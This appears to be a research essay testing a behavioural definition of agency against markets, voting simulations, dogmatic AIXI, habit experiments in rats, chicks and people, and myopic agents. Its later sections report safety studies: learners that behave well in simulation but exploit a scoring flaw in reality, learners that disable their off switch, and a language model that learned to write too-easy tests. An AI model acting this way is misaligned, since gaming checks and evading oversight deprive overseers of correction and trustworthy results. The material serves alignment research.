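| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

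Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5. If one kind of offer were more common than the other, they could randomize whether each veto applied, so that neither lost out. The pair would then act as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

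One caveat in *Why Not Subagents?* is that if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both want to sign. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that a market acts like a single agent to explain why those economists aren't rich, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could keep part of the gains. One plausible answer is that such contracts are hard to arrange. Sunder, citing the economist Leonid Hurwicz, notes that traders often benefit from misreporting what they want, and a contract among millions of people would be expensive to write and enforce. So the argument seems stronger for a few AI systems that can easily make binding agreements than for the world's stock markets.

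The adaptation criterion doesn't distinguish between markets with contracts and markets without them, because both can change their behaviour when trades start to have different effects.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether a market needs clever traders by replacing the humans with six buyer programs and six seller programs that named random prices. Each seller had a cost for every unit it could sell, and each buyer had a value for every unit it could buy. Sellers asked for a random price between the unit's cost and an upper limit of 200, and buyers bid a random price up to the unit's value. The programs therefore never made a loss, but they didn't learn, remember anything or look for the best deal.

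The experiment measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. Suppose two buyers value a good at 100 and 60, and two sellers can supply it at costs of 40 and 80. The largest possible gain is 60, from a single sale between the buyer who values the good at 100 and the seller whose cost is 40. If that buyer instead buys from the seller whose cost is 80, and the other buyer buys from the seller whose cost is 40, each sale gains 20. The total gain is then 40, so the market is 67% efficient.

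The random programs achieved about 99% efficiency, much the same as business students trading in the same kind of market. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug to explain this. When the programs could also name prices at which they would lose money, efficiency was lower and prices did not converge (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*).

A smaller example shows how random bids can produce order. A buyer values a good at 100, and two sellers have costs of 20 and 60. In each round, the buyer bids a random price between 0 and 100, and each seller asks for a random price between its cost and 100. The seller with the lower ask makes the sale if the bid is at least that high. Otherwise they all try again. The cheaper seller makes 85% of the sales because it can ask for lower prices, and the market is 92% efficient on average. If the sellers' costs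 swap, most of the market's sales move to the new cheaper seller, which now makes 85% of them, although every trader still follows the same rule.

Efficiency can fall to about 80% in a simple model Sunder describes, where one seller and one buyer should trade and many others should not. This happens because random bidding sometimes lets the others trade in their place.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss rule as a budget limit that the market imposes. There is no reason for a market to limit a buyer's money to what the good is worth to them, and the information needed to set that limit is usually unavailable. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is a small amount of rationality in the traders themselves. They also deny that prices converge. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices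 within a trading period was typically 8.53 with random programs and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that learned from past bids which prices others would accept.

This criticism seems right, and it limits what the experiment shows. The traders must at least refuse to trade at a loss, and steady prices seem to require some learning. But the market reached close to 99% efficiency without any trader adapting.

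Whether the random market adapts depends on how we describe it. If we treat each trader's cost as something the trader observes, the trader's policy is always "ask for a random price above my cost". The whole market is then like the mouse that can see the cheese, which varies its moves but not its policy. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group's policy cannot change if the policies of its parts never change, as long as the description of the group keeps all the information its decision depends on. A description of the market that omits individual costs doesn't meet this condition, so the market can appear to change its policy when the two sellers' costs swap.

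### Countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a market of buyers and sellers as an intuitive example of a group that is itself an agent. They test whether a group is an agent by checking whether we can predict what it does by treating it as a single agent with its own utility. They applied this test to simulated countries rather than markets.

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes an amount q and the world's total pollution is Q, a citizen's utility is

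aq − bq² − dQ²

The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and are harmed by the world's pollution. The simulation lowers a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculates the pollution levels at which no citizen would gain by voting differently.

To predict these levels, Jørgensen and colleagues gave each country a utility of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes among the citizens affect their country's utility, then calculated how much five agents with these utilities would pollute. They tested the predictions on 500 new cases against a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same after the citizens changed.

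They tried three ways of voting. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utilities, the country picks the level with the highest total reported utility, and a system of payments makes honest reporting each citizen's best choice. Under median voting, the country picks the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Average error of the baseline | Average error, treating countries as agents | Reduction in error |
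|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Whether it helps to treat a country as an agent depends on how it combines its citizens' wishes. Suppose a country has three citizens whose ideal pollution levels are 1, 5 and 9, and each citizen's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. If the country maximizes total utility, it chooses the average, which is 5. If it chooses the median, it also gets 5. When the third citizen's ideal rises to 18, the average rises to 8 but the median stays at 5. Under either rule, the country's choice follows from its citizens' wishes in a regular way. If a randomly drawn citizen decides instead, the country might choose 1, 5 or 18.

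The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is mainly a check on the method. The sum of citizens' utilities of this form has the same form, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that these countries would be agents with exactly the kind of utility they were looking for. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is a better test because nothing guaranteed that a utility of this form would fit.

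The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the changes among the citizens. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. The simulation therefore shows that the agent model fits under two of the rules, but not that the model is necessary. The country's utility also has to change whenever its citizens' tastes do, much as the pepper and mushroom market's goal changes with its traders' wealth.

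The failure under a random dictator is partly due to noise. Even someone who knew every citizen's utility would often mispredict the outcome, because they couldn't know who would win the draw. Once the draw is over, the country does exactly what an agent with the winner's utility would do. If the same citizen won every time, the country would fit the agent model perfectly.

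## Can something be an agent and still not adapt?

Some people have clear goals but don't adapt. They may have committed to a plan, refuse to believe that anything has changed, or be acting out of habit. If they are still agents, the adaptation criterion produces false negatives. Markets and beetle populations pose the opposite problem, because they adapt without clearly having goals of their own.

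### Sticking to a plan

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Suppose the ship then springs a leak, and they can only save everyone by landing on the Sirens' island. Ulysses shouts at the crew to land, but they follow his earlier order and tighten the ropes.

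Ulysses is a weak counterexample because he does try to adapt but can't change the ship's course. MacDermott and colleagues hold that a system needs some freedom to act before it can be an agent, so someone whose whole body is paralysed would not count. They add that whether something has agency depends on which variables someone is considering. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency over his lawn, but he could still walk around his garden. Similarly, Ulysses has no agency over where the ship goes, but he has some over what he shouts.

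A person who sticks to a plan without being physically restrained is a better counterexample. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen described a resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and carries it out even when she would prefer to do something else if she had no plan. For example, suppose thieves take £100 worth of goods from a shop 20 times a year, which costs the owner £2,000. She resolves to take every thief to court and puts up a sign saying so. Each case costs her £500 and recovers nothing, but thefts fall to one a year, so her yearly loss falls to £600. After each theft, she still goes to court, even though she could save £500 by letting the thief go.

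Then the cost of a case rises to £5,000. She knows the plan now costs her £5,100 a year, more than twice what the thieves used to take, but she keeps going to court. McClennen was defending people who stick to a plan while events unfold as they expected. A sensible plan could include an exception for rising costs, but plenty of people make plans without one and keep to them.

The change may have come too late. If a case costs c, the plan costs her £100 + c a year, which beats doing nothing only if c is below £1,900. If the courts had charged £5,000 from the start, she would never have made the resolution. She chose her policy when she made the resolution, and Kenton and colleagues don't expect agents to adapt to changes that come after that choice.

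However, in their account, the agent doesn't know about a change that comes after the choice. The shopkeeper knows exactly what the courts charge, and the increase is permanent, so it looks like the kind of change an agent should adapt to. To save the definition, we have to say that her choice happened once, on the day of the resolution, and that an experimenter must make any changes before then.

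This still works if she plans to ignore such changes. Suppose she expects to make excuses later, so she tells her lawyer to prosecute every thief and to disregard anything she says about the cost. At some point before she gave those instructions, news about court fees would have led her to give different ones.

It doesn't work if there was never such a day. Suppose she grew up with the family rule "prosecute, whatever it costs", and no news about costs would ever have made a difference to her. Kenton and colleagues could then look for adaptation in whoever made the rule, as they do with the designers of a thermostat. If her grandfather would have made a different rule if courts had been expensive, then she and her grandfather together meet the criterion. But it seems odd to say that she meets it only together with him, when she is the one who runs a shop, hires lawyers and gathers evidence.

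A better defence is that the shopkeeper's plan leaves many of the means open. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in 1987 that plans are usually partial, and that people work out the means as they go. If her lawyer starts losing every case, she will hire another. If the police stop answering the phone, she will walk to the station. So she adapts to changes in what gets a thief convicted. The formal test requires only one suitable change, so she can pass it if her utility is measured in convictions rather than profit.

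A real counterexample would have to be someone whose commitment covers every detail, such as a shopkeeper who would keep calling the same lawyer's number years after the lawyer died. This person is much less obviously acting as an agent.

### Dispositions that disappear when someone tests them

Philosophers have had similar trouble defining dispositions, such as fragility. A fragile glass might be defined as one that would break if someone struck it, just as an agent might be defined as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. C. B. Martin's 1994 paper *Dispositions and Conditionals* gave a counterexample to definitions of this form.

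Suppose we define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined attaching a dead wire to a device he called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Before anything touches it, the wire is dead but meets the definition. If the device works in reverse and makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, the wire fails the definition even while it is live.

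An agent can be like the live wire. A teenager, for example, may choose sensibly among ways of getting home but refuse to change her choice whenever she suspects that someone is trying to influence her. If an experimenter changed the effects of her choices and she found out, she would stop adapting at that moment. A thermostat is like the dead wire if a technician is standing by to rewire it as soon as anyone swaps the heater. It would appear to adapt, but only because of the technician.

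David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property that would make it break if someone struck it and it kept that property for long enough. This gives the right answer for both wires, since only the live one has the property that makes current flow. It also works for the teenager, who would adapt if she kept her usual way of making decisions.

It doesn't work when the property stays but something else blocks its effect. Mark Johnston's 1992 example is a fragile glass packed so well that it wouldn't break if struck, and Alexander Bird's 1998 example is a poison that does no harm because the person also takes an antidote. The shopkeeper seems to be in a similar position. She can still do the sums and see that going to court is a bad deal, but her resolution stops this from affecting what she does.

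Unlike the packing, which is outside the glass, the resolution is part of the shopkeeper. Toby Handfield and Bird argued in 2008 that a person lacks a disposition if whatever interferes with it is inside them and fairly permanent. By that standard, a teenager in a bad mood still has the disposition to adapt, but someone with a lifelong rule about prosecuting thieves has no disposition to adapt when the costs change. Randolph Clarke argued in the same year that an object can have a disposition even when something inside the object interferes with it.

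If we define an agent as something that would adapt unless something interfered, it is hard to exclude anything. Even the rock that blocks the pipe could count as an agent, because it would grow to fit a wider pipe if its being a rock didn't interfere.

### A learner that nobody can convince

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts by giving a probability, called a prior, to every environment that a computer could simulate. It updates these probabilities as observations and rewards come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but it comes about as close as anything to the economist's idea of an agent.

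*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI can stick to a policy even when it expects very little reward from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any policy a computer could follow and any threshold ε above zero, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above ε. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

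The proof adds one environment to an ordinary prior. This punishing environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts as long as AIXI follows the chosen policy. After the first departure, it sends AIXI to what Leike and Hutter call hell, a reward of zero forever. They give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, so their shares of the total are

punishing environment = 1/(1 + ε)

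ordinary prior = ε/(1 + ε)

If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so

expected reward from departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

AIXI keeps following the policy because doing so has the same value in the punishing environment as under the ordinary prior, and that value is assumed to be greater than ε.

For example, suppose AIXI can play either of two slot machines. Machine A pays out 1 on 20% of plays, and machine B pays out 1 every time. The dogma is "always play A". If ε is 0.1, the punishing environment has a probability of about 91%. Even if AIXI is otherwise certain that B always pays, playing B is then worth at most about 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps playing A, which pays 0.2 on average.

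More experience with A won't change this. As long as AIXI plays A, every result is exactly as likely in the punishing environment as under the ordinary prior, so Bayes's rule leaves the 91% unchanged. AIXI will learn A's odds very accurately but never find out what B does. In another example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third one right, while guessing at random would get half right on average.

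Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which priors are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result beyond AIXI to other collections of environments. It pairs each environment with a copy that is identical except that it sends the agent to hell if the agent departs from the policy.

Real animals can get stuck in a similar way. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Richard Solomon and his colleagues taught dogs to jump over a barrier to avoid an electric shock. After the experimenters switched off the shocks, some dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out that staying put is now safe.

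Suppose machine B used to pay nothing and an experimenter changes it so that it always pays. AIXI keeps playing A, so the experimenter sees no adaptation. But if A stops paying, AIXI's estimate of A will fall. If the ordinary prior still values B at 0.5, trying B is worth about 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, and AIXI will switch once A seems worth less than that. A single payout from B would then rule out the punishing environment for good. So AIXI can meet the one-sentence criterion, but only if the experimenter makes its preferred policy almost worthless. With ε at 0.001, A would have to seem worth less than 0.0005.

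### What would count as informing it?

Assumption 5 requires agents to be aware of the experimenter's changes. Kenton and colleagues describe what a system would do if it "knew" that the world worked differently, and the quotation marks are theirs. The test's result for dogmatic AIXI depends on what "aware" means.

If a chance to adapt means many runs after the change, then AIXI had that chance. It didn't respond to the change in B, so in this respect it doesn't behave like an agent.

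If it means receiving a message, an experimenter could make machine A's screen display "B now pays every time". But AIXI would treat this as another observation, and the punishing environment produces the same observations as the ordinary prior predicts until AIXI deviates from the policy. The message might raise the ordinary prior's estimate of what B would pay, but the punishing environment would still have a probability of 91%, so AIXI wouldn't switch to B even if the message were true.

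If it means believing the truth, the experimenter has to change AIXI's probabilities. AIXI would then switch to B at once, and the definition would count it as an agent, which seems right. But this means the experimenter has to identify a system's beliefs before finding out whether it is an agent. That is easy for AIXI, because its probabilities are part of its definition. It is much harder for a chick, and nobody could say what to change in a rock. The adaptation criterion was appealing partly because it seemed to need only experiments on behaviour.

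Another worry is that changing AIXI's prior replaces it with a different agent. We usually think a person can lose a religion and remain the same person, but people's beliefs normally change because of something that happens to them. Nothing that happens to AIXI while it follows the policy would be enough to cause such a change.

The experimenter could instead make AIXI try B. Researchers have proposed adding exploration to such learners because it improves their performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real. About 9% of the environments AIXI picked would come from the ordinary prior, and it would play B in some of these. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests that Self-AIXI, a related learner,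 should sometimes act at random, and proves that its performance would eventually come close to the best possible, with the gap depending on how often it acts at random. If AIXI played B at random once in every hundred plays, it would probably find out about B within a few hundred plays.

Leike and Hutter note, however, that one exploring learner has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the punishing environment were real, playing B once would ruin everything, so AIXI's refusal to experiment makes sense given what it believes. But Assumption 2 requires a best response to the machines' true odds, and AIXI plays a best response only to its beliefs.

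This makes dogmatic AIXI a better counterexample than the shopkeeper. It would play B if it expected more reward from B, so it has no commitment to playing A. It also isn't designed to ignore some of the consequences of its actions.

### Rats that kept pressing

In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported experiments with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Some rats had made 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Adams gave some of the rats in each group an aversion to the food by making them ill after they ate it. He then let all the rats press the lever without giving them any food. Among rats with 100 rewarded presses, those that had been made ill pressed less than those that hadn't, but among rats with 500, illness made no difference.

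Psychologists often call the first group goal-directed and say the second acts out of habit. In the second group, the sight of the lever seems to make a rat press it, whether or not the rat wants the food.

Adams changed the rats' utility rather than the effect of their action. Pressing the lever was a way to get the same food before and after the illness, but the rats no longer wanted that food. The one-sentence criterion covers only changes in what actions do, so it doesn't strictly apply. The formal test does apply, because it also allows changes to the mechanism for the utility. MacDermott and colleagues call an agent more robust if it adapts to more changes in its environment, and more retargetable if it adapts to more changes in its utility. By this measure, the second group of rats was less retargetable.

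The experimenters withheld the food during the final test to see whether a rat could combine two things it had already learned, that the lever brings food and that the food makes it ill. If the lever had kept delivering the food, even rats that had been rewarded for 500 presses would presumably have stopped pressing before long. Kenton and colleagues measure policies after learning has settled, so by their standard these rats were probably slow to adapt rather than unable to.

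Long training does not always produce habits. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained extensively to perform different actions for different rewards still responded when a reward lost value. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that had at least 100 training sessions with one lever for alcohol. On average, they still pressed it less if they had been drinking alcohol just before the test. Some rats became less sensitive to the loss of value as training went on, while others became more sensitive.

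Anthony Dickinson, who worked with Adams, has suggested that having only one thing to do might matter because a rat that presses a single lever at a high, steady rate rarely stops and finds that no food comes. It therefore loses track of what its pressing achieves. If this is right, the overtrained rat is like dogmatic AIXI and Solomon's dogs in that it doesn't know what would happen if it did something else.

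### Chicks and the retreating cup

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed the effect of an action. He put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a narrow alley with a food cup they had learned to eat from. A machine tracked each chick and moved the cup in the direction the chick moved. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did.

When one of these chicks walked towards or away from the cup, the cup moved twice as far in the same direction. Walking 10 cm towards the cup therefore widened the gap by 10 cm, and walking 10 cm away narrowed it by 10 cm, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could still reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk twice as far as usual. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other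 half, everything the chick could see moved with the cup.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup. The share of successful trials was as follows.

| | Cup moves half as far as the chick | Cup moves twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moves | 99% | 35% |
| Everything visible moves | 94% | 22% |

The chicks in the right-hand column kept chasing the cup away. Some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched off the machine after the last trial, they reached the food at least 97% of the time, so they hadn't failed earlier because they were too weak or too frightened.

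The adaptation criterion concerns this kind of change. The chicks still wanted the food, but walking had the opposite effect on their distance from it, and they had 100 trials in which to find out. Habit may not explain their failure, if habits come from practice. The chicks were only four days old when training began and had done very little walking, because they lived in small cages that were dark for most of each hour. Hershberger's explanation is that a chick works like a feedback controller. It picks something to approach, and its legs automatically do whatever normally makes that thing look bigger. When the effect of walking reverses, the controller makes the error worse, like a heating thermostat wired to an air conditioner.

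But some of the chicks did adapt for a while. When only the cup moved, nine out of ten chicks managed at some point to reach the food four times in a row from the most distant starting place. They learned to walk to a piece of glittering tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Then they got worse, turning towards the cup too early and chasing it away. Hershberger describes chicks walking away from the cup and pecking at the wall, then suddenly turning and lunging at the cup.

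When everything moved, one chick found a better solution. It walked sideways with its head up until it was level with a piece of tape above the cup, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. Even this chick chased the cup away if it lowered its head at the wrong moment, but it soon went back to walking sideways. Five of the other nine chicks never learned to reach the cup reliably, even from 7.6 cm away, and averaged about one success a day.

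Hershberger notes that a system that reorganises itself, as Ashby described, could in principle cope with this reversal. So Ashby's homeostat, which few people would call an agent, can recover from a change that most of the chicks did not adapt to. Hershberger concedes that the chicks might also have reorganised themselves given more time, but they showed no sign of it in ten days.

These five chicks still seem to be agents. They had learned to eat from the cup, and they would presumably have adapted to other changes, such as the food moving to a cup of a different colour. If so, they could still pass the formal test, which requires only one suitable change, but an experimenter who tried only this reversal would wrongly conclude that they weren't agents.

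### The difficulty of giving people habits

If long training made people unable to adapt, false negatives would be common, since people spend much of their lives doing things they have done thousands of times. Psychologists have tried to produce this effect in the laboratory, mostly without success. An experiment with 31 participants, published in 2009, found that people who had trained for three days to press buttons for snacks were more likely than people who had trained for one day to keep pressing for a snack they were tired of eating.

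de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to show such an effect, including two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In one of the others, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other. Some had two practice trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, against 2 points for the other wrist, and extra practice made no significant difference. A version with loud noises gave similar results, even for people who had practised 96 times with each signal.

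de Wit and colleagues class this as a loss of value, like the illness in Adams's experiment. But it is arguably a change in what the action does, because pressing the pedal used to prevent a shock and now prevents nothing. Which description is right depends on whether the diagram treats the shock or the press's success in avoiding it as the utility. The same is true of Adams's rats. If what they wanted was to feel well, he changed what the food did to them and not what they wanted.

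Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a clearer change of effect. People saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. At first, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. Later, without warning, not pressing began to earn coins 90% of the time, while pressing still earned them 60%. Over a two-minute block, always pressing would then earn 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would earn 108.

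Participants trained on one shape for 24 blocks over three days, and on another for only six. In the first experiment, with 50 people, the rate of pressing fell from 90% to 38% for the shape with more training, and from 88% to 36% for the other. Two further experiments, with 57 and 147 people, also found no effect of extra training. Four days of training made no difference either in an earlier experiment, which Molinero and colleagues describe. It was reported in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), where Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues call habits "extremely hard to elicit in the lab". Four laboratories jointly tested whether training changes how people respond to a loss of value, and also found no overall effect.

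Some participants in Molinero and colleagues' experiments did keep pressing, but they also tended to say that pressing still helped them earn coins. They hadn't noticed the change, so they were pursuing their goal with a false belief rather than acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the other kind of test in *The evaluation of devaluation*. If an experimenter fails to make a reward less attractive, people will keep working for it because they still want it, and this can look like a habit. An experimenter who uses the adaptation criterion could make either mistake, and so deny that someone is an agent because of a failure in the experiment.

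People may still have habits that these tests miss. Most of the tests ask people to hold back a response, which may be easier than replacing it with another, and they usually give people enough time to think. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised one set of responses to symbols for a long time and then had to learn a partly different set. They made more habitual errors when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, but not when they had longer. So the same person can fail to adapt when given half a second and succeed when given more time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast an agent adapts by making changes at different timescales, which would describe such a person better than a yes-or-no answer about whether they adapt.

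## Does an agent that ignores later consequences count?

Dogmatic AIXI and the overtrained rats may fail to adapt because they don't know what would happen if they did something else. A myopic agent, which weighs only the near consequences of its actions, can fail to adapt even when it knows what will happen. For example, someone who eats a whole cake despite knowing they'll feel ill tonight still eats it for a reason.

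### A mouse with a short horizon

Suppose a mouse gets 1 now and y later if it goes right, and nothing if it goes left. The mouse multiplies later rewards by g, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about them. It goes right whenever

1 + gy > 0

If g = 0.9, the mouse switches to going left once y falls below about −1.11. If g = 0.1, it switches once y falls below −10. If g = 0, no value of y makes it switch, and it goes right even if doing so later brings a reward of −1,000,000. But it goes left if the experimenter reverses the immediate reward, so that going right brings a reward of −1 now.

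If the diagram includes both rewards, the formal test finds an agent in all three cases. With g = 0.9, the mechanisms for both rewards have terminal edges to the mouse's policy. With g = 0, only the mechanism for the immediate reward does, which is correct because the mouse cares only about that reward. But if the diagram includes only the mouse's choice and the later reward, a mouse with g = 0 never responds, and the test finds no agent. Similarly, someone who modelled only how a company's decisions affected the climate in 2200 might conclude that the company wasn't an agent.

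Most agents give little or no weight to some later consequences. If the mouse discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The mouse would change course only if that reward fell below about −194, so an experimenter who couldn't make it that low would see no response.

It therefore makes sense to ask what a system adapts to, not only whether it adapts. Kenton and colleagues describe adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence a particular variable. The mouse with g = 0 isn't trying to influence the later reward, so "no" is the right answer for that variable. It becomes a false negative only if someone concludes from it that the mouse isn't an agent.

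An agent can ignore immediate consequences as well as later ones. Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues point out that if an action's effects change while the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps behaving the same way. The critic does respond to the change, because its objective is accurate prediction, and its new predictions then change what the actor does. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent faithfully represents the pair, although neither part seeks reward by itself.

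### Learners that ignore their supervisor

A year before Kenton and colleagues proposed their definition, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied how learning programs respond when a supervisor sometimes overrides their actions, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In one experiment, a program chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it got the opposite of what it chose. It could then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In the simulation, the reward was 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards were 2 and 3.

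Whenever the program entered reality, the supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which reduced the program's reward by 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each program 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Learning method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
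|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action from what happens after the program actually carries it out, and assumes the program will be free to take the best action at the next step. Overrides therefore don't affect what it finally learns, as long as the program gets to try everything often enough. The same is true of Virtual Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so it learns that entering reality ends badly, but it ignores the chance that the supervisor will override its current action. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, so they take full account of the supervisor.

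The program that adapted best was also the most deceptive, since it behaved well in the simulation to exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the Q-learning program is arguably preferable, because its failures make the flaw obvious. In another experiment, the programs that ignored overrides left their off switch alone, while the others disabled it. But ignoring overrides also led these programs to drink a bottle of whisky that would make many of their later moves random, while the others avoided it.

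Kenton and colleagues reanalysed this kind of problem and drew a link from the override to the program's policy, because ignoring the override is generally not a best response. A Q-learning program has no such link, and this can make it fail the whole test. If an experimenter overrides every choice of a Q-learning mouse by tossing a coin to decide whether to carry the mouse left or right, its policy still follows the cheese. The link from the cheese to the policy therefore fails the second condition for a terminal edge, as it did for the mouse that kept aiming for the cheese on ice that sent it either way at random.

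This is a worse false negative than the myopic mouse, because adding the right reward to the diagram doesn't help. The result changes if the diagram leaves out the override and treats the mouse's actual move as its decision. Once moves have no effect, the program's estimates for left and right become equal, so it has no reason to respond to the cheese.

Later work has found that learners can respond to overrides in other ways, or not respond at all. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they did better than expected. The policy learns nothing from steps that a supervisor overrides, so it can remain unreliable in the states where the supervisor often intervenes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two learners on a landing task. Both learned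 to avoid interventions, but one did so by staying away from the ground, while the other learned to land.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a different approach to off switches, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train programs to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, the programs learned to do nearly as well as possible for each length while choosing almost at random between lengths. Ideally, such a program would adapt to what it could gain within a run of a given length, but would not try to extend its run for any reward.

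### Choosing what an agent ignores

Langlois and Everitt suggested that designers could deliberately use such blind spots to make programs easier to control. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a way to do this for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs.

Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. A path-specific objective instead calculates the agent's reward as if its actions had no effect on where the person is. Pushing the person then doesn't increase the reward, so the agent takes the long way. If the person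 falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

If the person became impossible to push, the ordinary agent would switch to the long way, while the path-specific agent would carry on as before. But the path-specific agent would still adapt if the long way began to carry a penalty, so the formal test can identify it as an agent.

An agent can have an effect without adapting to it. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated an article recommender and trained it to ignore its influence on users' preferences. This slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

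### Myopia with an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses myopia as a safety measure. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains a system as if g were zero, so later rewards don't count, but adds a reward for how useful an overseer expects the current step to be.

In the two-step example, suppose the overseer adds an approval value, a, to the reward for going right, so that the mouse goes right when 1 + a > 0. If y is −5 and the overseer foresees this, it can set a to −4.5. The mouse then goes left, as a mouse with g = 0.9 would. If y changes to 5 and the overseer doesn't find out, the mouse keeps going left. The mouse adapts to the approval and not to y, but the mouse and the overseer together adapt to y, much like a thermostat and its designers.

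The aim is to prevent a system from learning plans in which several steps together earn a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has an incentive to influence its current reward, its current approval and the state they depend on, but no later state or reward. They then compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

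- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it got lower scores in training, but its programs did better on independent tests.
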